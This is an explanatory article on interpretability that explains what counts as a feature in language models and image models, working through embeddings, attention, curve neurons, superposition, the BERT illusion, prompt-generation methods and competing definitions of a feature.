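# What counts as a feature in a language model, and how to identify one

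## What happens inside a language model, and where could a feature be found?

In research on neural networks, a feature is, loosely, something in a network's internal state that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input. For example, one part of an image model might respond to curves, and one part of a language model might respond to words of dislike. Looking for features is part of interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers who studied image models first used the word this way, and others later applied it to language models. Researchers who study language models still disagree about exactly what the word should mean and how to show that a model has a given feature. A language model contains several kinds of internal object, and much of the disagreement depends on which kind a researcher has in mind.

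*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the book's example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program picks a next word according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Chat assistants work the same way, with the question as the text so far and the answer as a likely continuation.

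Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often with the preceding space attached. English tokens mostly match words, so "I hate the movie" typically becomes the four tokens "I", " hate", " the" and " movie". German words are split more often. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein.

The sentence about the movie comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a study of which words drive a network's judgement that a text is positive or negative. The networks in the study were recurrent, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers, so we will trace the sentence through a transformer, but first we will describe how a program judged such a sentence when people still chose its features by hand.

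### Features that people wrote down

In older language processing, a feature was an input that a person defined. Examples from Li and colleagues include parts of speech, named entities, word shapes (the pattern of capitals, lowercase letters and digits) and facts about a sentence's grammatical structure. A program computed each feature from the text, and training set its weight.

In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through an example of a classifier that describes a movie review by six numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results and a constant of 0.1.

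| Feature | Weight | Their sample review | "I hate the movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of negative words | −5.0 | 2 | 1 |
| Contains "no" (1 or 0) | −1.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Contains "!" (1 or 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural logarithm of the length | 0.7 | 4.19 | 1.39 |

The sample review gets a total of 0.833. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any total z to a number between 0 and 1, and here it gives a 70% probability that the review is positive. With the same weights, "I hate the movie" gets a total of −5.0 + 0.5 + 0.97 + 0.1 = −3.43, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of about 3%.

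In this system, it is easy to tell what the second number means and how much it contributes to the total, but both become hard later. Here, someone defined the number as a count of negative words, and the sum shows that it contributes −5.0 to the total of −3.43, while the other terms together add 1.57.

Designing features by hand was laborious. To decide whether a period ends a sentence, a designer might need one feature for a lower-case word, one for a known abbreviation, and one for "St." after a capitalised word, since that is probably a street. Designers reduced the work with templates that generated features automatically, such as one for every pair of words that occurs before a period. Each generated feature still had a description that a person could read. More recent systems learn their representations from text instead of using hand-designed features.

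### From labelled numbers to unlabelled ones

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and each place in the list is a dimension, or coordinate. Early kinds of word vector had dimensions with names. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues described words by ratings on three scales: pleasantness, intensity of emotion, and degree of control. "Heartbreak" was (2.5, 5.7, 3.6), as Jurafsky and Martin recount. Another kind of vector counts how often other words appear nearby. In text from Wikipedia, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times and "computer" twice, so on those two dimensions it is (442, 2), while "digital" is (5, 1670).

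In learned vectors, which researchers call embeddings, the dimensions have no names. Word2vec, a method from 2013, starts by giving every word a random vector, then runs through a large body of text. Where "apricot" stands near "jam", it moves the vector for "apricot" a little towards the one for "jam", and further if the current vectors give that pairing a low probability. It also moves "apricot" away from a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". After many such steps, words that appear near similar words have similar vectors. No one decides at any step that the seventeenth number is for fruit. Jurafsky and Martin say that these embeddings are usually 50 to 1,000 numbers long and that their dimensions have no clear interpretation.

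A transformer has a table of embeddings, one vector per token in its vocabulary, which it learns along with its other parameters while training to predict the next token.

### Directions and dot products

Suppose a tiny model has two-number embeddings, with the invented values (3, 4) for "hate", (−3, −4) for "love" and (4, −3) for "movie". Neither coordinate is a good measure of sentiment, because the neutral word "movie" scores higher than "hate" on the first and nearly as low as "love" on the second.

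We can also combine the two entries in a word's vector into a weighted sum, 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results is called taking their dot product. Here the second vector is the weights, (0.6, 0.8), which define a direction, a line through the space at an angle to both axes. Because the weight vector has length 1, the dot product measures how far the word's vector reaches along that line.

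| Token | Embedding | Along (0.6, 0.8) | Along (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hate | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 |
| love | (−3, −4) | −5 | 0 |
| movie | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

The first direction sorts the words by dislike, and the second separates "movie" from the other words. The two directions are at right angles (their dot product is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0), so a vector can change along one without changing along the other.

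Dot products also measure similarity, but longer vectors can give larger values even when their directions are the same. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors removes this effect and gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Jurafsky and Martin represent words by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near them, and get a cosine of 0.996 between "information" and "digital" and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

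### The sentence in a transformer

The transformer looks up the embeddings of the four tokens and then keeps one running vector at each token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised the name residual stream for this running vector and a way of thinking about it: each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so nothing disappears unless a later layer subtracts it. A layer has two parts, attention and then a block of neurons. After two layers the vector at a position is

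h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the embedding, a₁ and a₂ are what attention added, and m₁ and m₂ are what the neurons added. (This leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the general form of the sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, and point out its use for such research: it splits the computation into separate contributions.

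Streams in real models are wide. For example, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at every position. The values a model computes for a particular input are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights that produce them stay fixed after training.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At the position of " movie", a head multiplies the running vector by a learned matrix to get a query, and at every position up to and including this one it computes a key and a value the same way. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by a constant, gives a score for each position. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing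 each result by the total. If the scores for the four tokens are 0, 5, 0 and 0, then " hate" gets a weight of 0.98 and the others less than 0.01 each. The head averages the values using these weights, applies one more matrix and adds the result to the stream at " movie". Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine where the head takes information from, separately from the values and the last matrix, which determine what information it takes.

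In the two-number model, suppose that a head copies the vector for "hate" unchanged, and round the weight of 0.98 up to 1. The position of " movie" then holds (4, −3) + (3, 4) = (7, 1). Along the dislike direction this vector measures 5, and along the movie direction it also measures 5. Both pieces of information are there, though neither 7 nor 1 looks like either of them. (A real head copies less than this. It works with perhaps 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can pass on only part of what a position holds.)

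The block of neurons, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. Each neuron takes the dot product of the running vector and its own incoming weights, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the result. In the original transformer, that function replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron with incoming weights (0.6, 0.8) and a constant of −2 would have an activation of 5 − 2 = 3 on (7, 1). On the bare embedding of "movie", it would get 0 − 2 = −2, so its activation would be zero. The activation is then multiplied by the neuron's vector of outgoing weights, and the product is added to the stream. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Newer models such as Llama 3 use gated variants, in which a second set of weights scales each neuron up or down, but the overall structure is the same.

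After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the running vector with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is that token's score, or logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The prediction comes from the final position, here " movie", because each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole input.

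The networks of Li and colleagues instead produced scores for sentiment classes. A language model has no such classes, but we can follow the sentence with a question about its sentiment and compare the logits of " negative" and " positive". Either way, we get a single number whose causes we can investigate.

### Gradients

With hand-made features, a feature's weight was the amount the total changed per unit change in that feature. A transformer has no single weight between one coordinate of an embedding and the final logit, because the coordinate affects the logit through many layers and non-linear functions. The closest substitute is the gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each input changes slightly.

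The score S = x² − 2y equals 1 at the point x = 3, y = 4. Raising x by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.06, and raising y by 0.01 lowers it by 0.02. The rates of change are therefore 6 and −2, which make up the gradient (6, −2). The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights at every point, but the gradient of S changes with x. A gradient only describes small changes around one input, so the first rate can be zero at x = 0 even though moving x from 0 to 3 would raise the score by 9.

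Computers can calculate all the rates at once by working backwards from the output through the layers, a procedure called backpropagation. Each step of training uses it to find how the model's error changes with each weight, then shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Interpretability researchers instead keep the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the embeddings or to activations in later layers. Li and colleagues used embeddings with 60 dimensions, so "I hate the movie" gives 240 rates, one for every dimension of every word. They called the sizes of these rates saliency scores.

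### Where a feature could sit

The smallest candidate for a feature is a single dimension of an embedding, such as the first of the 60 numbers for "hate", or a single coordinate of the residual stream at a later layer.

A neuron is also a single number, but it sits inside the block where a non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately. Researchers inspected individual neurons before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues cite studies from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons in recurrent networks tracking quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation.

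A direction may involve every coordinate, as (0.6, 0.8) does in the two-number model. Any space with more than one dimension has infinitely many directions, so a researcher looking for features among them needs a way to choose. One influential line of work holds that a model can use more directions as features than it has dimensions.

Some properties may need a group of directions together. A single direction gives one number, which is enough to represent how negative a word is, but a position on a map takes two. *Talking Heads*, a study of how transformer layers pass information to each other, reports that models place features in small subspaces of the residual stream and that later layers read from these subspaces. It describes a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Barez and colleagues also allow for curved shapes within such a group of directions.

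We stipulated that (0.6, 0.8) stands for dislike in the two-number model, but we have no such stipulation for the 32-layer model with its 4,096-number stream. On a four-token sentence, that model produces 4 × 4,096 × 32 = 524,288 residual-stream values, not counting neuron activations. A dimension, neuron or direction in it might count as a feature if it varies with some property of the text, or the rest of the model might also have to use it. We also need to know what evidence, from gradients or from experiments that change the activations, would show that a particular one qualifies.

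## What was a feature in an image model, and how does the idea carry over to text?

The most thorough early attempt to show that a unit has a particular meaning was *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). It examined InceptionV1, an image model that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog, and argued that some of its neurons detect curves. At the time, some researchers took meaningful neurons for granted, while others suspected that image networks mostly pick up texture and that people were misreading the neurons that seemed meaningful. Curves made a good test case because they fall in complexity between edges, which nearly everyone agreed that networks detect, and things like ears and faces, which many doubted that they detect.

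InceptionV1 applies each neuron's weights at every place in the image, so a neuron has a separate activation at each place. The ten curve neurons are in an early layer called mixed3b. Each one fires (has a high activation) for curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, at one orientation. Training only pushed the network towards naming the right category, not towards detecting curves.

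### Seven arguments that a neuron detects curves

Olah and colleagues begin with feature visualisation. A program starts from a random image, computes the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to the pixels, shifts each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. For the curve neurons, this produces a picture of curves. Everything in the picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so they regard this as causal evidence. In *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, Nick Cammarata and co-authors added a term that rewards variety among the generated images, and still got only curves.

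A second argument uses dataset examples, the real photographs on which a neuron fires. The photographs that activate it most strongly contain curves at the expected orientation, and the weaker ones contain curves that are too flat or slightly tilted. For one neuron, 3b:379, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels matched the activations well. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, mostly weakly. But many of the weak cases have no obvious curve. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total activation, and Cammarata and co-authors attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images.

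Photographs can also mislead. Many of those that activate 3b:379 most show clocks, so someone who had only the photographs might call it a clock detector. Synthetic images avoid this problem because they can show a curve and nothing else. These curves produce activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate the neurons strongly. The drawings also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes to a curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations.

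The joint tuning argument concerns the curve neurons as a group. As we rotate a photograph that activates one curve neuron, that neuron's activation gradually falls and the neuron for the next orientation becomes more active. Together, the neurons cover all 360 degrees.

The remaining three arguments rely on weights. The first concerns how the network builds the detector. A curve neuron gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one per position. When the earlier detector has the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. When it has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. The second argument concerns how later layers use the detector. Neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve neurons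 in the way one would expect. The third is that a person can use this understanding of the algorithm to set all the weights by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did so in *Curve Circuits*, and their artificial neurons approximate the real ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that some rare second kind of image might also activate the curve neurons. Still, the arguments largely make up for one another's weaknesses. Feature visualisation explores only the extreme of a neuron's range, but dataset examples also include weaker activations, and the weights give evidence that does not depend on anyone's choice of images.

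### A neuron for cats and cars

The same methods also revealed neurons with no single meaning. One neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that the neuron isn't responding to something they have in common. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic.

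Polysemantic neurons make the weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues also found a possible reason such neurons form. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top, but the next layer spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same spot, so later layers can usually distinguish them, and the network doesn't need a separate car neuron in that layer. Olah and colleagues called this superposition.

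### Reading passages instead of looking at pictures

Dataset examples are the easiest of the seven arguments to carry over to text. A researcher runs the model on a large body of text, records a unit's activation at every token, and reads the passages where the activation is highest.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did something close to this before transformers existed. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the source code of the Linux operating system. An LSTM is a recurrent network with memory cells that carry numbers from one character to the next. Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character of text by the value of a cell. One cell was on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Others tracked comments, the conditions of if-statements, and the depth of indentation. The quotation cell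 worked on a quotation of about 230 characters, even though training passed error signals back over at most 100 characters, so it had apparently generalised from shorter quotations.

These cells are easy to accept because the property is marked in the text. For less visible properties, passages are much worse evidence than photographs. A person can notice the common shape in a page of photographs in seconds, but passages take time to read and can resemble each other in topic, grammar, length or a single word. Suppose a unit activates strongly at " movie" in "I hate the movie". It could be responding to films, negative opinions, first-person statements, the object of a verb, or the fourth token of a text. An early image neuron depends on only a small patch of the image, which a researcher can crop out and show, whereas a unit in a transformer may depend on anything earlier in the text.

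*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how badly this can go. BERT is a transformer from Google that learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of them. The researchers gave it 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They recorded the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They call each number a neuron, but in the terms used here it is a coordinate of the residual stream.

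The Quora questions that activated coordinate 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who looked at only one of these sources would have reached a clear but wrong interpretation.

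Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set contained a unit's top sentences or random ones.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

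The most worrying row is the one for random directions, which look just as meaningful by this test as the model's own coordinates. A clear pattern in a unit's top passages is therefore weak evidence that the unit is special.

They give three reasons for the illusion. First, the four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so well separated that a simple classifier can tell which source a sentence came from. Second, similar sentences lie close together within each region, so the sentences farthest along any direction belong to some cluster, and the top ten will look alike even if the direction as a whole means nothing. Third, people are prone to find patterns, and the six annotators differed a lot in how many they reported.

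Some directions carried over between sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less common across the fifths. This held for 23% to 30% of coordinate-token pairs within a single source, compared with 1.7% by chance. It held for 1.9% of pairs in all four sources. They advise testing any interpretation on several datasets.

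Coordinate 221 poses a different problem from the cat and car neuron, 4e:55. That neuron's several meanings could show up in one collection, because ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs for such work, contains both cats and cars. Coordinate 221 seemed to have one clear meaning in each source, and only comparing the sources showed that it had more than one.

### Generated prompts

Feature visualisation should help here, since it does not depend on a collection of text. But it relies on changing the input a little at a time, which is possible with the pixels of an image but not with tokens. In the two-number model from the previous section, "hate" has the embedding (3, 4), which measures 5 along the dislike direction. Gradient ascent could move the embedding to (6, 8), which measures 10, but no token has that embedding, so it does not correspond to any text.

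Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, met this problem in a small recurrent model trained on image captions. When they optimised the embeddings directly, the results had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest real word. They instead kept a set of probabilities over the vocabulary at each position and fed the model the average of the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. Using a technique called the Gumbel softmax, they added random noise and slowly sharpened the probabilities until almost all the weight was on one word.

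The resulting five-word texts activated their target units more than the best five-word sequences from the captions. For the unit that raises the score of "race" as the next word, the best real sequence was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The generated one was "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with 13.32. It is nonsense, but it reveals that motorcycles matter as well as horses, which the real sequence does not. (The misspelling is in the model's vocabulary.)

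In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that the input be a real word. For each of 924 coordinates of BERT's layer outputs, they optimised a free vector in a single token position to maximise its activation. The average activation was 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best single word in the vocabulary. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the nearest word, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words cannot faithfully describe what single neurons encode.

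That conclusion seems too strong to me as a general rule about what neurons do on text, because BERT never receives such vectors in normal use.

 They also compared the vectors only with single words, so a unit that responds to a phrase would look weaker than it is.

Later methods search over real tokens directly. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, start from a random prompt of 12 tokens. The gradient gives a rough estimate, for each position and each token in the vocabulary, of how much a swap would raise the activation. The program tries some of the promising swaps, keeps the best result, and repeats. Prompts found this way tend to be gibberish, so the score to maximise is

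score = activation − λ × (average surprise per token)

where the surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives it. A larger λ favours more natural text. Since the right value differs from unit to unit, the program runs eight values at once and lets the researcher choose.

In Pythia-12B, an open language model, Thompson and colleagues found a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example", "i.e." and "so if", and to the Spanish "ejemplo". Generated prompts also contained "exmaple" and "example f.ie.", which a search of ordinary text would be unlikely to find. "Example f.ie." combines two triggers, which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. However, only the prompts that produced activations above 5 were mainly about examples, and many unrelated prompts produced lower activations. Another neuron, in layer 3, had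 no clear meaning even at its highest activations, which came from prompts involving words for components, numbered lists and the word "depending".

The search is also unreliable. Over 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start. When Thompson and colleagues targeted random directions in the residual stream and allowed only fairly natural prompts, the generated text activated those directions slightly less than the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text did.

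Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, studied why the search gets stuck. Their targets were latents of sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Swaps that the gradient ranked higher were hardly more likely to help, which makes sense because a gradient describes small changes and replacing a token is a large one. The biggest improvements still came disproportionately from the top ranks. Their own method first builds several separate groups of prompts from likely next tokens, then improves each group using both gradient-guided swaps and swaps that the language model proposes. On 486 latents of Google's Gemma 2 2B, it beat the plain gradient-guided search 70% of the time.

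Cardoso and colleagues also question whether it is worth making prompts sound natural. Three raters scored prompts for 60 latents, and adding a penalty on unnatural text to the plain search did not significantly improve the scores. Prompts with higher activations were easier to interpret, whether or not they were gibberish. But the raters could see a written explanation of each latent and its top passages, and it is easier to see that a strange prompt fits a known description than to work out the description from the prompt. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, had named the difficulty of analysing such prompts in isolation as the main limitation of the approach.

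### Minimal pairs and gradual changes

Synthetic examples are easy to make for text. The usual form is a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one respect, such as "I hate the movie" and "I love the movie". If a unit is active on the first and not on the second, the difference can't be due to films or first-person statements, because both texts have them. Thompson and colleagues automated a version of this by trying 32 replacement tokens at each position of a prompt and recording how far the activation fell. They found that a layer 2 neuron depended on the last few tokens and a layer 17 neuron on earlier ones.

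Researchers can't vary text as finely as a drawn curve, which they can rotate by one degree without changing anything else. The words "hate", "dislike" and "love" can be ordered by sentiment, but the steps between them have no fixed size, and the words differ in how common they are and in the phrases they appear in. Replacing "hate" with "don't like" also changes the number of tokens.

This is a bigger problem for joint tuning, which requires a property that varies smoothly and a family of units that divide it up between them. Few properties of text vary smoothly the way orientation does. The closest early case is a cell that Karpathy and colleagues found, whose value starts high at the beginning of a line and decays with each character until the next line break. Position in a line increases in equal steps, but one cell covers the whole range, rather than a family of units dividing it up.

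### Weights and effects on the output

The curve in the 5 × 5 grid is visible because the weights have the same spatial layout as the image. A transformer neuron's incoming weights apply to the unlabelled coordinates of the residual stream. Taking the dot product of these weights with each token's embedding ranks the tokens by how strongly they would drive the neuron if their embeddings reached it unchanged. This ranking is less informative in later layers, because attention and earlier neurons have added to the stream. How much information attention moves from one position to another also depends on the text, so there is no fixed grid to look at.

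Researchers can write weights by hand in simple cases. Karpathy and colleagues remark that it is easy to write weights for a memory cell that tracks whether the text is inside quotation marks. It is much less clear how to write weights that detect dislike, which can depend on negation, irony and whose opinion the text is reporting.

The argument from use carries over better, because a language model produces text that we can read. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) gave the best-known early example in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte, which is roughly the next character. They then trained simple classifiers on the network's final state to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and found that one unit accounted for most of the classifiers'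 accuracy.

On IMDB movie reviews, a single threshold on this unit's value classified 92.30% correctly, and a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. Radford and colleagues infer that nearly all of the network's information about sentiment is in this one unit. But the comparison shows only that the other units add little to it. They could contain copies of the same information without changing the accuracy.

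Radford and colleagues also held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated reviews. Setting it to +1 produced praise for hammocks and trousers, and setting it to −1 produced complaints about broken products and wasted money. These results are stronger evidence than top passages, because changing a unit that was only correlated with sentiment would not change the text. Some of the negative reviews contained positive sentences, possibly because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

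What the network learned about sentiment still depended on its training data. On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy hardly rose with more labelled examples, and Radford and colleagues suggest that it had learned little from product reviews about things like hospitality and atmosphere. They did not expect a network trained on novels to develop the same representation.

### Eyes in drawings, code and prose

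Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, later studied how Anthropic's language models process drawings written as text. Some were ASCII art, in which keyboard symbols form the picture, so that two @ signs may be a pair of eyes. Others were SVG, a code that describes a drawing as a list of shapes with positions and colours. The researchers removed every comment that might identify the drawing or its parts. The units they studied were again latents of sparse autoencoders, trained on a middle layer, and they call these latents features.

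In the model Haiku 3.5, one feature was active on the eyes of an ASCII face, on the circles that stood for eyes in an SVG face, and on prose about eyes in several languages. The newer Sonnet 4.5 had features for eyes, mouths and noses that were also active on both kinds of drawing. These very different kinds of text suggest the same meaning for a feature, though they share almost no words that could explain it. This is close to the opposite of the BERT illusion, where each source of text suggested a different meaning.

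The tests of context keep the eyes and change their context. An @ activates the eye feature only if a little of the face appears above it. An underscore for the top of the head and slashes for the forehead are enough. In SVG, the feature activates only if a circle for the face comes earlier. When Tarng and colleagues moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared, even though the drawing still had all its parts.

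Order matters so much because each position can use only earlier ones, so at a circle at the start of the code, the model has no information about the face. In an SVG drawing of a dog, Tarng and colleagues moved one eye's circle to the top of the code, and only that circle lost activation. In another dog, drawn by a person, the nose came before the eyes and activated no nose feature until the researchers moved it after the eyes. Drawing order would make no difference to an image model.

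The features also activate on the wrong parts of a drawing, which gives some evidence of what they track. In the first dog, the ears and nose activated the eye feature somewhat. When Tarng and colleagues moved the lines of the mouth away from the eyes in the code, the mouth feature was most active on the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle that could well be a mouth in another drawing. They report that the features are mostly robust to changes of colour and size, but they also list the colour of circles among the clues that affect the eye feature in the simple face, so it is unclear how far this robustness extends. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary, and it shows selected features on selected drawings without counting what else activates them.

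Finally, they tested whether such features can change a drawing. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the code of a smiling face and asked for a similar one. Without intervention, it drew another smile. They then steered the model by pushing its activations along a feature's direction as it wrote. A negative push on a feature they call "say smile" produced a frown, in both SVG and ASCII art, and a weaker push produced a straight mouth. If the feature stood only for the presence of a smile, we might have expected the negative push to remove the mouth, so the feature may represent something more like how happy the face looks.

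"Say smile" also differs in kind from the feature that is active on eyes. It is active just before the model is likely to write something related to smiling, and it raises the probability of those tokens. Tarng and colleagues found that features of this kind worked better for steering than features that respond to existing text. The frown is therefore good evidence that "say smile" affects what the model draws, but it does not show that the model uses the eye feature to draw eyes.

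## What do researchers mean when they call something a feature?

The "eye feature" that Tarng and colleagues found in Haiku 3.5 was a latent of a sparse autoencoder. Other researchers would use "eye feature" to mean a neuron, a direction in the residual stream, or the eyes in the drawing. The choice of definition affects how we answer basic questions, such as how many features a model has and whether two models share one.

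### Three definitions from 2022

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and had doubts about all of them.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. "Expresses dislike" is then a feature of "I hate the movie", but so is "mentions a film or has an odd number of tokens". Elhage and colleagues object that this definition treats cat, car, and cat plus car alike, although the first two seem like features and the third seems like a mixture. The definition also leaves out what made the word useful, that certain properties, such as curves, appear in many different networks.

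A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. This excludes the film-or-odd-number property, which nobody would call a concept, but it also excludes properties that people have yet to understand. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. It would be odd if that structure became a feature of AlphaFold only once a chemist understood it.

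Elhage and colleagues had a third definition in mind when they wrote their paper, that a feature is a property a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. Curves meet this definition, because researchers find curve neurons across vision models above a certain size. It is less clear whether dislike does. Radford and colleagues did not expect a network trained on novels to develop their sentiment unit, so the answer seems to depend on a network's training data as well as its size.

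This definition is also hard to apply to a property that has so far appeared only in polysemantic neurons, because the larger network needed to test it doesn't exist. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is unhelpful in this case, which is by far the more common one. They expect even very large models to keep many features in superposition (packed into fewer dimensions than there are features), although any particular feature should eventually get its own neuron as models grow.

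### Variables of an algorithm, or properties a researcher can change

Other definitions start from the network's computation. On a strict view, training has produced an algorithm, and features are its basic variables, like the variables a programmer might recover from compiled code. On a looser view, a feature is any noticeable property of the input that the model represents, as long as researchers can manipulate that representation and the output changes in a sensible way.

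Barez and colleagues take a view close to the looser one. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects how that concept shows up in the model's behaviour. They use "concept" to mean any distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it, so the AlphaFold structure could count.

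Radford's sentiment unit meets the looser standard because fixing its value changed the tone of the generated reviews. It may not meet the strict one, because the unit could be a running total of several more basic quantities, which would then be the variables.

Basic variables are difficult to identify even in tiny networks. In a small network that does only modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock), researchers have explained the same block of neurons three times. They first checked every possible input and showed that the block in effect multiplies sines and cosines, but did not explain how. A later hypothesis was that the neurons multiply by approximating two squares and subtracting one from the other, since (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 = xy. A closer analysis then found that the neurons approximate an integral.

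### Eggs and cubes

The number of features in a network can be ambiguous even when we know everything about the network. For example, consider a hypothetical network that classifies pictures of red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. At one layer, the first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second is 1 for a cube and −1 for an egg. We can describe this layer with two features, colour and shape, or with four, one for each kind of object.

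| Object | Colour | Shape | Red cube | Red egg | Blue cube | Blue egg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red egg | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cube | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue egg | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both descriptions reproduce the activations exactly. The vector for a red egg, (1, −1), can be written as one unit of red minus one unit of cube, or as one unit of a "red egg" direction.

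Looking at the next layer doesn't settle the question. Suppose the layer computes the score for "red cube" by adding the two coordinates, which gives 2 for a red cube, 0 for a red egg or a blue cube, and −2 for a blue egg. This sum is the dot product of the activation with (1, 1). We can describe the layer as combining colour and shape or as measuring the activation along the red-cube direction, because the arithmetic is the same.

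Now suppose there are twenty pictures, five of each kind, and the layer has a third coordinate for minor clues such as a furry surface. One blue egg is (−1, −1, 0.4) and another is (−1, −1, 0.1). The two-feature description leaves out the third number. The four-feature description can include the average furriness of blue eggs, so it is more accurate. A twenty-feature description, with one feature per picture, is exact and needs only one active feature at a time, but it gives no information about a twenty-first picture.

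A method that optimises for accurate reconstruction with few active features could therefore return four features, or twenty, even if the person who built the network had only colour and shape in mind. This happens with sparse autoencoders, as discussed under the methods for finding features.

The two-feature description has an advantage if the network does more than name these four objects. If another part of the network answers questions about colour alone, colour explains both behaviours. The two-feature description also scales better. In an example that Elhage and colleagues take from neuroscience, four shapes in four colours need sixteen units if each combination has its own, but only eight if shapes and colours have separate units.

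The longer lists are still useful for some purposes. If the network treats all blue eggs much the same way, a tester can check four cases instead of every picture. And if a model has memorised something, such as the birthdays of celebrities, one feature per item may be the right description, because there is no shorter rule.

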